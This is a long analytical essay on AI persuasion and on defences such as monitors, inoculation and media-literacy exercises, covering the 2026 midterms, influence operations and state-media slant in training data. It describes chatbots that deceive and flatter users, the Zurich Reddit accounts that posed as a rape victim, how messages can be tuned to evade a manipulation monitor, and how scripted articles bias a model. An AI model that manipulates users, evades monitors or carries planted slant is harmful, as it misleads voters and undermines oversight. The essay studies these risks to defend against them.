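Orchinik and Rand do not describe their chatbots as responding to the warning. A persuader that expected a warning could admit to possible bias at the start, concede a few minor points and present the other side's case weakly. The conversation would then look like the balanced discussion that the warning had taught people to want. Participants in these experiments read the warning just before the conversation, but a persuader outside the laboratory could also wait until people had forgotten it.

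### Warnings during the conversation

A program that monitors a conversation could warn people when they are being manipulated. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built one as an animated dog that stays on the screen and reacts when it detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other manipulative patterns. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to behave manipulatively in both tasks.

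People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the dog, 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of detection, and 63.0% when it also required a written response. The last figure was not significantly different from having no dog, and briefing people beforehand did not significantly help either. But with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect, and Orchinik and Rand's much larger experiments show that a warning in advance can work.

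People hardly ever identified the manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got the warnings that worked did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. Across all participants, people flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery. Participants who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the bad advice.

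Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise earlier shopping studies that found a similar gap between noticing persuasion and resisting it. In one, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence. In another, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product.

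An attacker could adapt to the dog quite easily because it relies on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The attacker could test messages against the monitor until they passed, much as Dezfouli's adversary was trained against a model of human players before it was used on real ones. The monitor's owners could keep retraining it, but users would have no obvious sign that it had fallen behind. Using an open-weight model may also eventually let people run the monitor on their own computers, without sending their private conversations to another company.

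People also get used to repeated warnings and start ignoring them, as security researchers have found. False alarms from a monitor can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a different monitoring system's errors steered users away from accurate information.

### Arguing back

People often resist persuasion by thinking of reasons why the other person is wrong. Each objection strengthens their original opinion by giving them another reason to keep it. They seem to do this less when a machine is trying to persuade them.

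*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model always argued against the participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more.

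This seems to be because people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. Participants in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. When the researchers told people that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

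That last result fits the label experiment, in which people also read a single message and the AI label made almost no difference. Labels may have a larger effect in a conversation. If people argue less with a machine, a notice that they are talking to an AI could make them easier to persuade. The notice might still be worth having, since people have a right to know what they are talking to, but it would need to come with a warning that the AI may be trying to influence them.

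Other evidence on this point is mixed. In a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, described in Reason, participants moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, and an unusually convincing argument may have led them to guess that it was. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which belief in conspiracy theories fell whether or not people recognised their conversation partner as an AI.

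People may give up an argument about exercise more readily than one about something they care about. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of the conversations between conspiracy believers and GPT-4 Turbo. The believers knew they were talking to an AI, and the most committed resisted vigorously. One wrote, "I think you're an AI model that can't distinguish nuance". Another complained that the chatbot saw "everything as sunshine and rainbows". A third was "not as quick to trust official government sources".

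These replies differ from the objections in the exercise debates because the believers attacked the chatbot's judgement more than its evidence, though the quotations can't show how common such replies were. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, because it attributes human failings such as gullibility to the chatbot. It is a strong defence against a persuader that relies on presenting many facts, since someone who thinks a chatbot believes everything it reads can dismiss a long list of facts as easily as a short one. In these conversations, though, it mostly protected false beliefs from good evidence.

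A persuader could adapt by no longer citing official sources and posing as an outsider who shares the believer's gloomy view of the world. An honest debunker would have trouble doing this because much of its best evidence comes from official sources, but a persuader willing to deceive would have more freedom.

Schools and AI companies could teach people to argue back, perhaps just by suggesting that they try to change the chatbot's mind. Tomaino's experiments suggest that this would make people harder to persuade. It might not make them better at judging which claims are true, because arguing strengthens a person's original opinion whether or not it is right. A chatbot could also weaken the defence by pretending to concede a minor point, which would satisfy the user while leaving the rest of its case unanswered.

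### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a disease after receiving a weakened virus. A person who hears a weak argument against her views, along with its refutation, should be better prepared for a strong one. According to Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, McGuire and later researchers found that this protects people better than giving them more arguments for what they already believe. The person must also realise that her position is open to attack, which psychologists call threat. More threat doesn't necessarily produce more resistance, but *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that there may only need to be enough of it to get people thinking.

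McGuire's method defended particular beliefs, but most recent work teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques, so that one lesson can protect against many messages. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos about five techniques, including emotional language, false dilemmas and scapegoating. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and shows a harmless example, in one case from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Komissarov reports that about 5.4 million YouTube users saw such videos in an experiment, at roughly five cents a view, and that viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

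After a lesson, people may spot more bad content only because they have become more suspicious of all content. Suppose they believe 60% of true stories and 30% of false ones before the lesson, and 50% and 22% after it. They now spot 78% of the false stories instead of 70%. But their discernment, measured by d′ as we did earlier for the Russian quizzes, hardly changes (0.78 before and 0.77 after), while their distrust, measured by c, rises from 0.14 to 0.39.

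Researchers have argued about whether inoculation just makes people more sceptical of all news, as the psychologist Tom Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games had increased scepticism of all news without improving discernment. A second group collected its own data the following year and reached a similar conclusion. Leading supporters of inoculation then reanalysed a larger set of 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

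The larger sample is good evidence, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining them won't remove it.

The choice of test material seems to matter a great deal. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, note that earlier work had mostly used invented posts that made no true or false claims. They ran five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real examples of true and false news, some written in emotionally manipulative language. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Truthful people also write emotionally, so emotional language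 is only a rough guide to what is false.

When Pennycook and colleagues combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, discernment did improve. It improved because people believed true headlines more, whereas a lesson that only spread distrust would be expected to make them believe those headlines less.

People also have to recall the lesson without a researcher's help. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,832 participants on a simulated social media feed. Some watched a 90-second inoculation video, then carried on scrolling as they normally would. The video made them share fewer emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts invented to test for emotional manipulation. When the researchers added posts that used other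 manipulative techniques, or used real tweets instead, they found no reliable benefit.

Results are likely to be weaker still outside the laboratory, where people are more distracted. Inoculation against climate disinformation has also had narrow effects. In one analysis in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about judging accuracy improved judgement of false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but not of the other three kinds tested.

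AI persuaders raise a more basic problem for lessons on spotting manipulation techniques. The most persuasive chatbots mostly presented facts calmly, so someone taught to look for outrage, scapegoats and false dilemmas might find none of them. Educators could teach people to look for selective evidence instead, but it is much harder to spot.

Komissarov proposes a course in which students experience AI's failures firsthand, for example by discovering that a chatbot has invented a reference or agreed with them when they were wrong. This is closer to McGuire's idea than a lecture would be, and it targets real weaknesses of chatbots. The evidence so far is limited to informal observations from teaching. The course might also teach students to rely on signs that better systems no longer show, since a student who learns to catch invented references may relax when all the references are real.

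### How long the lessons last

Forgetting protects people from persuasion, as in the British experiments, where most of the AI's effect was gone after ten months. But people also gradually forget what they have learned about resisting persuasion.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. One tested whether reading a text about the scientific consensus on climate change protects people against a misleading petition. Among people who had not read the text, the petition lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree that humans cause global warming from 84% to 80%. Among those who had read it first, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. Another experiment tested *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation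 to learn how it works.

The table shows the benefit of each lesson in standard deviations.

| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a repeat lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in a little over a week. Repeating the lesson about eight days after the first may have helped, but the difference between one lesson and two was not quite significant. Videos could also remain effective for a month. How long a lesson worked depended mainly on how much of it people remembered, and much less on how motivated they were to defend themselves.

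People who see propaganda every day get regular practice with its tricks, so they should remember them better than they would after a single lesson, though this helps only against the same tricks. An AI persuader could choose when to act, such as the day before an election, while a teacher has to guess when students will need the lesson.

The text about climate change had a more lasting effect than the game, perhaps because people only had to remember one fact and one misleading petition. But protection this narrow is easy to evade, because a persuader who found an audience well prepared on the scientific consensus could talk about the cost of heat pumps instead.

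### Lessons about television in Russia

The closest test of whether a heavily manipulated population can be taught to resist persuasion took place in Russia in the autumn of 2023. In a memo for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, Shirikov and Syunyaev describe how they taught more than 2,000 Russians to notice media bias without mentioning it. A direct warning from Western researchers about propaganda would have looked like political interference, so they presented the study as simple exercises in content analysis.

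Participants watched news clips and counted how often the clips showed Russia, its officials and other countries favorably or unfavorably. They completed 16 exercises in three rounds, several weeks apart. One group watched only the arts channel Kultura. A second watched Kultura and the main state channel, Rossiya-1. A third watched Rossiya-1 and RTVI, a private channel with more balanced political coverage. Two weeks after the last exercise, the researchers asked participants about the channels, the government and the war in Ukraine.

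As the researchers had hoped, the participants noticed that Rossiya-1 favoured the government, remembered this weeks later and became better at guessing which channel had run a story. But they did not become more sceptical of Rossiya-1. In the groups that had analysed it, 77–78% said they got news from it, compared with 72% in the group that had watched only Kultura. The exercises may have made people more interested in news of all kinds.

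Comparing the two channels had a clearer benefit. By the end, 23% of the group that had analysed RTVI named it as a news source, compared with 9% in the other groups. That group also considered RTVI less biased and more independent than other participants did. Both groups that had analysed political news approved of the authorities somewhat less and worried more about the war.

Almost all of the change in news habits and political views came from people who already criticised Putin or followed some independent media. Putin's supporters also learned to recognise the bias, but carried on as before. In the AI Watchdog experiment, by contrast, warnings changed behaviour even though people rarely recognised the manipulation.

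These Russians did not become generally distrustful or much more resistant to state television. The course took only a few hours over about two months, so a longer one might have achieved more. Shirikov and Syunyaev expect that its effects would have grown with repetition. But explaining the bias again is unlikely to change much if people already see it and don't mind it.

The exercises also depended on having two channels to compare. Someone talking privately with a chatbot has nothing to compare its answers with unless they look for it, for example by asking a second chatbot the same question and requesting the strongest case on the other side. That would help reveal omissions that are hard to see in a single conversation. The comparison would be less useful if the same company or government controlled both chatbots, as it was for Russian viewers who checked one state channel against another.

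## From one conversation to a whole population

Researchers who test AI persuaders pay people to talk to the AI. A political campaign or a foreign government first has to win people's attention, while its opponents compete for the same people. To affect an election, the people it persuades must keep their new opinion until election day and then vote. Nobody has yet shown that AI persuaders changed the opinion of a whole population, but most of the evidence is too crude to reveal a small effect.

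### Getting people to listen

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps: a voter receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) studies both steps. In two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots built on Anthropic's models of the time were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside the experiments.

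About $200 of advertisements on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations. When the advertisement offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw it and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would lead to about 1.1 million conversations. In the first experiment, the chatbot's effect on support for an immigration policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 after five weeks. If the 1.1 million conversations had the same lasting effect, they would win over about 57,000 people, or one in 2,300 of those who saw the advertisement.

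Chen and colleagues estimated that it cost $48–74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. Simon cites these figures in arguing that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. But the comparison depends on lopsided assumptions. The researchers assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the experiments, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median expert said 14%. An advertisement costing 5 cents per viewing would then persuade 0.7% of viewers, so each persuaded voter would cost

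$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7

On that assumption, advertisements are much cheaper than chatbots. In all these figures, a "persuaded voter" is someone who came to support a policy, such as lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Few of these people would change their vote as a result.

People may refuse to listen to a machine. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, tried a system that made almost 1,000 AI phone calls in five minutes. Diemer says in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. Yet in the first of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. Disclosing that a caller is an AI may therefore prevent many conversations from starting without making the rest much less persuasive. But people hang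 up on human callers too, and Diemer's campaign had none for comparison.

The messages that do reach people usually have little effect on how they vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analysed 49 field experiments on advertising and on contact such as canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted people long before the election, but the effect faded before anyone voted.

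By election day, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label. The experiments with AI fit this pattern, since chatbots changed Americans' views far more on a Massachusetts ballot proposal about psychedelic drugs than on Trump and Harris. A better persuader might still succeed where canvassers failed, but it would face the same party loyalties.

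### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a chance to see whether AI persuasion works outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that it doesn't, citing evidence from advertisements, text messages, opinion polls and covert operations. Most of the figures are correct, but several are weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests.

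Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. More than 90% of that money was meant to help Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one ad that showed the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan and three other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such ads were often too absurd to work. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, couldn't remember any of them but considered them useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes.

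These are opinions, and nobody in the report measured an advertisement's effect. The Republicans' defeat doesn't show the effect either, because they might have lost by more without the advertisements. In Texas, an AI advertisement supporting Ken Paxton in the Republican Senate primary showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary. His campaign and supporters then made deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and Paxton lost the general election. Neither result shows what effect the AI content had.

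The advertisements that people recognise as AI may also be the worst ones. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 AI advertisements by September, with spending of just under $80 million. Its researchers looked for news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and they warn that they must have missed some. This search could easily miss a convincing advertisement with no disclaimer, but not an obviously artificial one. As a result, AI advertisements as a group look cruder than they probably are.

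Campaigns also used AI in ways that viewers couldn't see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans used Aaru, a platform that simulates groups of voters and predicts how they will respond to an advertisement. This resembles the optimised attack described earlier, with simulated people in place of real ones. The resulting advertisement could look ordinary. Republicans who used Aaru praised it, but that doesn't show it won any votes.

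Even if we knew reliably that AI advertisements had failed, we would learn little about chatbots. A video advertisement made with AI still lasts perhaps 30 seconds and can't answer questions; AI mainly makes it faster and cheaper to produce. In the British experiments, chatbots persuaded people with long replies full of claims.

### What the polls can show

Tadepalli considers the polls the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds, voters should have swung late towards the Republicans, who used AI most, and the polls should have missed part of that swing. Republicans would then have done better than the polls predicted, but they did worse.

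The polling figure is right. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democrats' margin by an average of about 4 points in 27 races for governor and the Senate. But polls would have missed only people who changed their minds late in the campaign. The Wesleyan researchers had identified 33 AI advertisements by May, and anyone who began supporting Republicans that summer would have told pollsters so in October.

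Polls are also often wrong for other reasons. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polls by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to pollsters' models of who would vote, while Pew Research Center considers it too early to identify the cause. If AI advertisements gained the Republicans half a point late in the campaign, the average miss would have been 4 points without them, and nobody could tell. The polls are evidence against a late swing of five or ten points caused by AI, but very few people would have expected advertisements to have that large an effect.

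### A million text messages

Chatbots that text voters are closer to what researchers have tested. A campaign loads a chatbot with its speeches and policies and sends voters an opening message. The chatbot then answers anyone who replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot.

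Tadepalli writes that in this campaign only 10–20% of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. That figure actually comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, who was describing people who reply to such chatbots in general. Combining the two figures still gives a rough idea of what a large campaign might achieve. Suppose that it texts a million voters and that 4% of those who stay for an hour change their vote:

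1,000,000 × 1.7% = 17,000 people reply

17,000 × 10–20% = 1,700–3,400 people stay for an hour

1,700–3,400 × 4% = 68–136 people change their vote

Each step involves an assumption. The first is that a million voters elsewhere would reply as often as 23,000 West Virginians did. Vector's totals imply a similar rate, about 1.2%, with over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts. But in July the firm gave a response rate of 5–10%, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), though its totals at the time implied about 1%. The higher figure may include people who replied only to say "stop". If everyone counted in it had held a real conversation, the campaign would gain 200–800 votes.

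The second assumption, that only people who stay for an hour can change their minds, is probably too strict, since the experiments changed opinions in conversations that typically lasted six to 14 minutes. An hour of texting may also include long gaps while the voter does other things. If 4% of everyone who replied switched, the campaign would gain 680 votes.

The 4% is only a guess. In the American election experiment, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Someone can feel slightly warmer towards Harris and still vote for Trump, so this shift doesn't mean that 4% of them would switch. The calculation also assumes that everyone who stays could still be won over, but a campaign's own supporters may be the most eager to chat.

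A persuaded person then has to keep the new opinion until election day and vote. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month.

| Assumptions | Votes gained per million people texted |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 68–136 |
| 5–10% reply instead of 1.7% | 200–800 |
| 4% of everyone who replies switches | 680 |
| Basic calculation, but only a third of the effect lasts until election day | 23–45 |
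| Basic calculation, but only half of those who switch vote | 34–68 |

Finally, the calculation ignores the 983,000 people who don't reply. If the text annoyed one in 10,000 of them enough to vote the other way, the campaign would lose 98 votes, about as many as it gained in the basic calculation. A few hundred votes rarely decide an election, although George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A change that small wouldn't show up as a change in public opinion.

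The campaigns' chatbots also differed from those that did best in experiments. Convos, a company that supplies them, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and its chatbots discuss only what the campaign has given them. Vector trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a technique that did worse in the British experiments than simply telling a model to be persuasive. A voter reading short texts on her phone would probably see far fewer than the 37 claims per conversation that made AI so persuasive in the laboratory. The midterms were therefore a poor test of the best laboratory methods, although campaigns may not be able to use those methods if voters won't read long texts.

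Campaigns may gain more from listening than from persuading. Parsi's staff received every conversation, along with a score for how closely the voter agreed with him, and Parsi phoned people the chatbot had rated as strongly opposed.

The chatbots' effect on the people who reply would be fairly easy to measure. A campaign could randomly give half of them a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answers questions about polling places, then ask everyone later how they voted. To have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference, it would need answers from about 2,500 people in each group, which is feasible with 17,000 replies. Comparing everyone who received a text with everyone who didn't would be impractical, because detecting 100 extra votes per million people would take about 400 million people in each group, more than the population of the United States.

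### Covert operations

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to change opinion or behaviour in a target population. Its organisers don't have to admit who they are, so they might gain more from AI than a campaign does. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, including several from Russia, China and Iran.

OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. The lowest of its six categories is for operations that stay in one community on one platform. Operations move up the scale as their material spreads to more communities and platforms, then to mainstream news media and celebrities. The top category is for those that provoke a policy change or some other concrete response, or that create a risk of violence.

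According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That is good evidence that they failed, since a post nobody reads can't persuade anyone. A high score would be weaker evidence of success, because journalists and celebrities sometimes spread propaganda to mock it.

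However, the first report is from 2024, and the models have improved a lot since. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches on its own systems. A government that ran an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in these reports, and neither would one that used ChatGPT carefully enough to escape notice.

Outside researchers have measured the effects of the best-known Russian operation, which human staff at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran on social media around the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared American Twitter users' survey answers with the posts in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Users saw far more posts from American news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship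 between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Bail and colleagues (2020) followed about 1,200 Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and also found no substantial effect from interacting with the agency's accounts.

Neither study was an experiment, and both could have missed small effects or effects on a few people. They are still much better evidence than the number of posts or accounts, which the press often reported as if it showed influence. The agency mostly reached people who already agreed with it, and its posts were a small part of what they read. AI would have let it write more posts in better English, but more people wouldn't necessarily have seen them.

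Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a clever line from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. That may be true of a single account, but a reader who sees hundreds of them may conclude that most people oppose the export controls. Some Russians change their opinions to match what they believe the majority thinks, and other people probably do too.

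*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) warns that one operator could soon control thousands of AI accounts with distinct personalities and memories. These accounts could join online communities, adjust their posts according to how people respond, and create the appearance of agreement. Older bot networks are easier to catch because they tend to post the same text at the same time.

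The warning describes a plausible danger, but it isn't evidence that such a swarm has changed public opinion. A swarm would need real people to see its posts. It would have the best chance in small communities such as a town's Facebook group, where 20 new members with the same opinion could look like a majority. Even there, neighbours would know many of the real members.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

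Tadepalli explains the gap between the experiments and real life by calling the experiments persuasion in "easy mode". The participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and trust the chatbot by default. Linch reaches a similar but less certain conclusion, guessing that AI's persuasiveness falls somewhere between an ordinary person's and a professional's. This is a compromise between the experiments, which alone would suggest that AI is at least as persuasive as a typical professional, and AI's apparently small effects in the world, to which Linch gives more weight.

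A small effect would be invisible, as the numbers for the text messages show, so AI might be having one. But much of the alarm about superhuman persuasion concerns large effects. If AI let one side persuade a tenth of the electorate, we would expect campaigns to notice and spend as much as they could on it.

Another is that campaigns have barely started. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that by July. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting. This is a good reason not to treat the midterms as conclusive. Experience could help campaigns write better messages, but wouldn't necessarily make voters more willing to answer them.

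Covert persuasion may also have worked without anyone noticing. We can't rule this out, because we only know about the operations that were exposed. But a lack of evidence is no reason to believe it has happened. The Internet Research Agency was covert too, and when researchers eventually obtained data on its audience, they found no sign of a large effect.

In the best example of covert success, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The experiment caused an outcry. According to Linch, the AI accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid contractors rated arguments GPT-4o wrote in the forum's style, the model scored only around the 78th percentile. The accounts in the Zurich experiment lied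 freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

This shows that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to listen and don't know they are in an experiment. It also suggests that ethical limits may lead researchers to underestimate what a dishonest persuader can do. But r/ChangeMyView is one of the few places where people ask strangers to change their minds, so the Zurich accounts had no trouble getting attention. Together with the midterms, the experiment suggests that persuaders now find it harder to get people to listen than to convince them.

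### Influence through ordinary assistants

No campaign has to pay for the attention people already give to the chatbots they consult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman. The newspaper suggests that the midterms may have been the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers.

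Even a very weak influence could matter here. Suppose a million voters ask an assistant for advice, and a slant in its answers changes the votes of one in 200. That would be 5,000 votes, at least 36 times as many as the basic calculation gives for a million text messages. The one-in-200 rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Honest advice would change some votes too.

Campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots say. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that recommended campaigns explain their candidates' positions clearly online, because chatbots draw on party platforms and campaign websites. The chatbots also frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. It is legitimate for a candidate to publish a clear tax policy, but governments that control the news can influence chatbots in the same way on a much larger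 scale.

In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined whether state control of the media influences language models' answers. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to more than 70% of their language's speakers. They put about 134 questions per country to versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in English and in the national language. GPT-4o then judged which of ChatGPT's two answers was more favourable to the country's government and institutions, and Claude Opus did the same for Claude's. The less free a country's press, the more likely the answer in its own language was to be the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so.

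This correlation could have other causes, so Waight and colleagues traced the process in detail for China. In one public collection of internet text used to train language models, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

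The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2, additional training on such articles. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves seem to have mattered. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

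Commercial models showed the same pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics without knowing the original language, and 75.3% of the time they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-language version about half the time, as expected by chance. The slant also appeared with questions that real people had asked online.

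Waight and colleagues don't know exactly what text the companies used, and they think most of this influence has so far been unintentional. Their comparisons show only that one answer is more favourable than another, and the English answer may not be neutral. They didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. The models in the main study are old, but they report similar results from newer ones for three of their six studies.

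This kind of influence could get around a defence that people develop under propaganda. Putin's critics resist pro-Kremlin stories partly because they know which side the state channels are on. A chatbot that has absorbed the same stories repeats them without showing their source, and it may come from a foreign company they have no reason to suspect. They might still recognise a familiar slogan, but would find it harder to recognise the same story in a calm summary with new wording.

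Excluding state media from the training data would only partly solve the problem, because just 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread to other parts of the internet. A company could remove the difference between languages by having its chatbot translate every answer from English. Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English answers have, including any from Chinese state media, since the additional training also affected Llama's English answers.

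## How far a more capable persuader could go

In the contest with human experts, AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points in 15 minutes. Some people expect later systems to move it much further, even to the point of making almost anyone believe almost anything. Those systems can't be tested yet, but economists have worked out how far an ideal persuader could move a perfectly rational audience. The limit is higher than most people would guess, though well short of total control.

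### The limit for a rational audience

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows that he designed the investigation to win convictions.

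With no investigation, she acquits everybody. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a flawed test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then test positive:

share who test positive = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance of guilt after a positive test = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

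A positive test takes the judge exactly to 50%, so she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. A negative test proves innocence. Her beliefs still average 30%:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The prosecutor is limited because a rational person cannot expect the evidence to make her more confident on average. If she did, she would already be more confident. Evidence that raises her belief in some cases must therefore lower it in others. Someone who starts with belief p and acts only once her belief reaches a higher level t will act at most p/t of the time. If she thinks a claim is 1% likely and acts only at 50%, she will act at most 2% of the time.

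Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational audience would win the prosecutor more convictions. Even a machine much cleverer than the prosecutor could not raise the conviction rate above 60%.

The judge also loses nothing, since she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether she uses the investigation or acquits everyone without it. The 30 innocent people sent to prison do lose. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* notes that in this classical model persuasion can never leave a rational person worse off on average, because she could always ignore the evidence. A persuader who wants people to act against their own interests therefore needs something that the model rules out.

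### How real audiences differ

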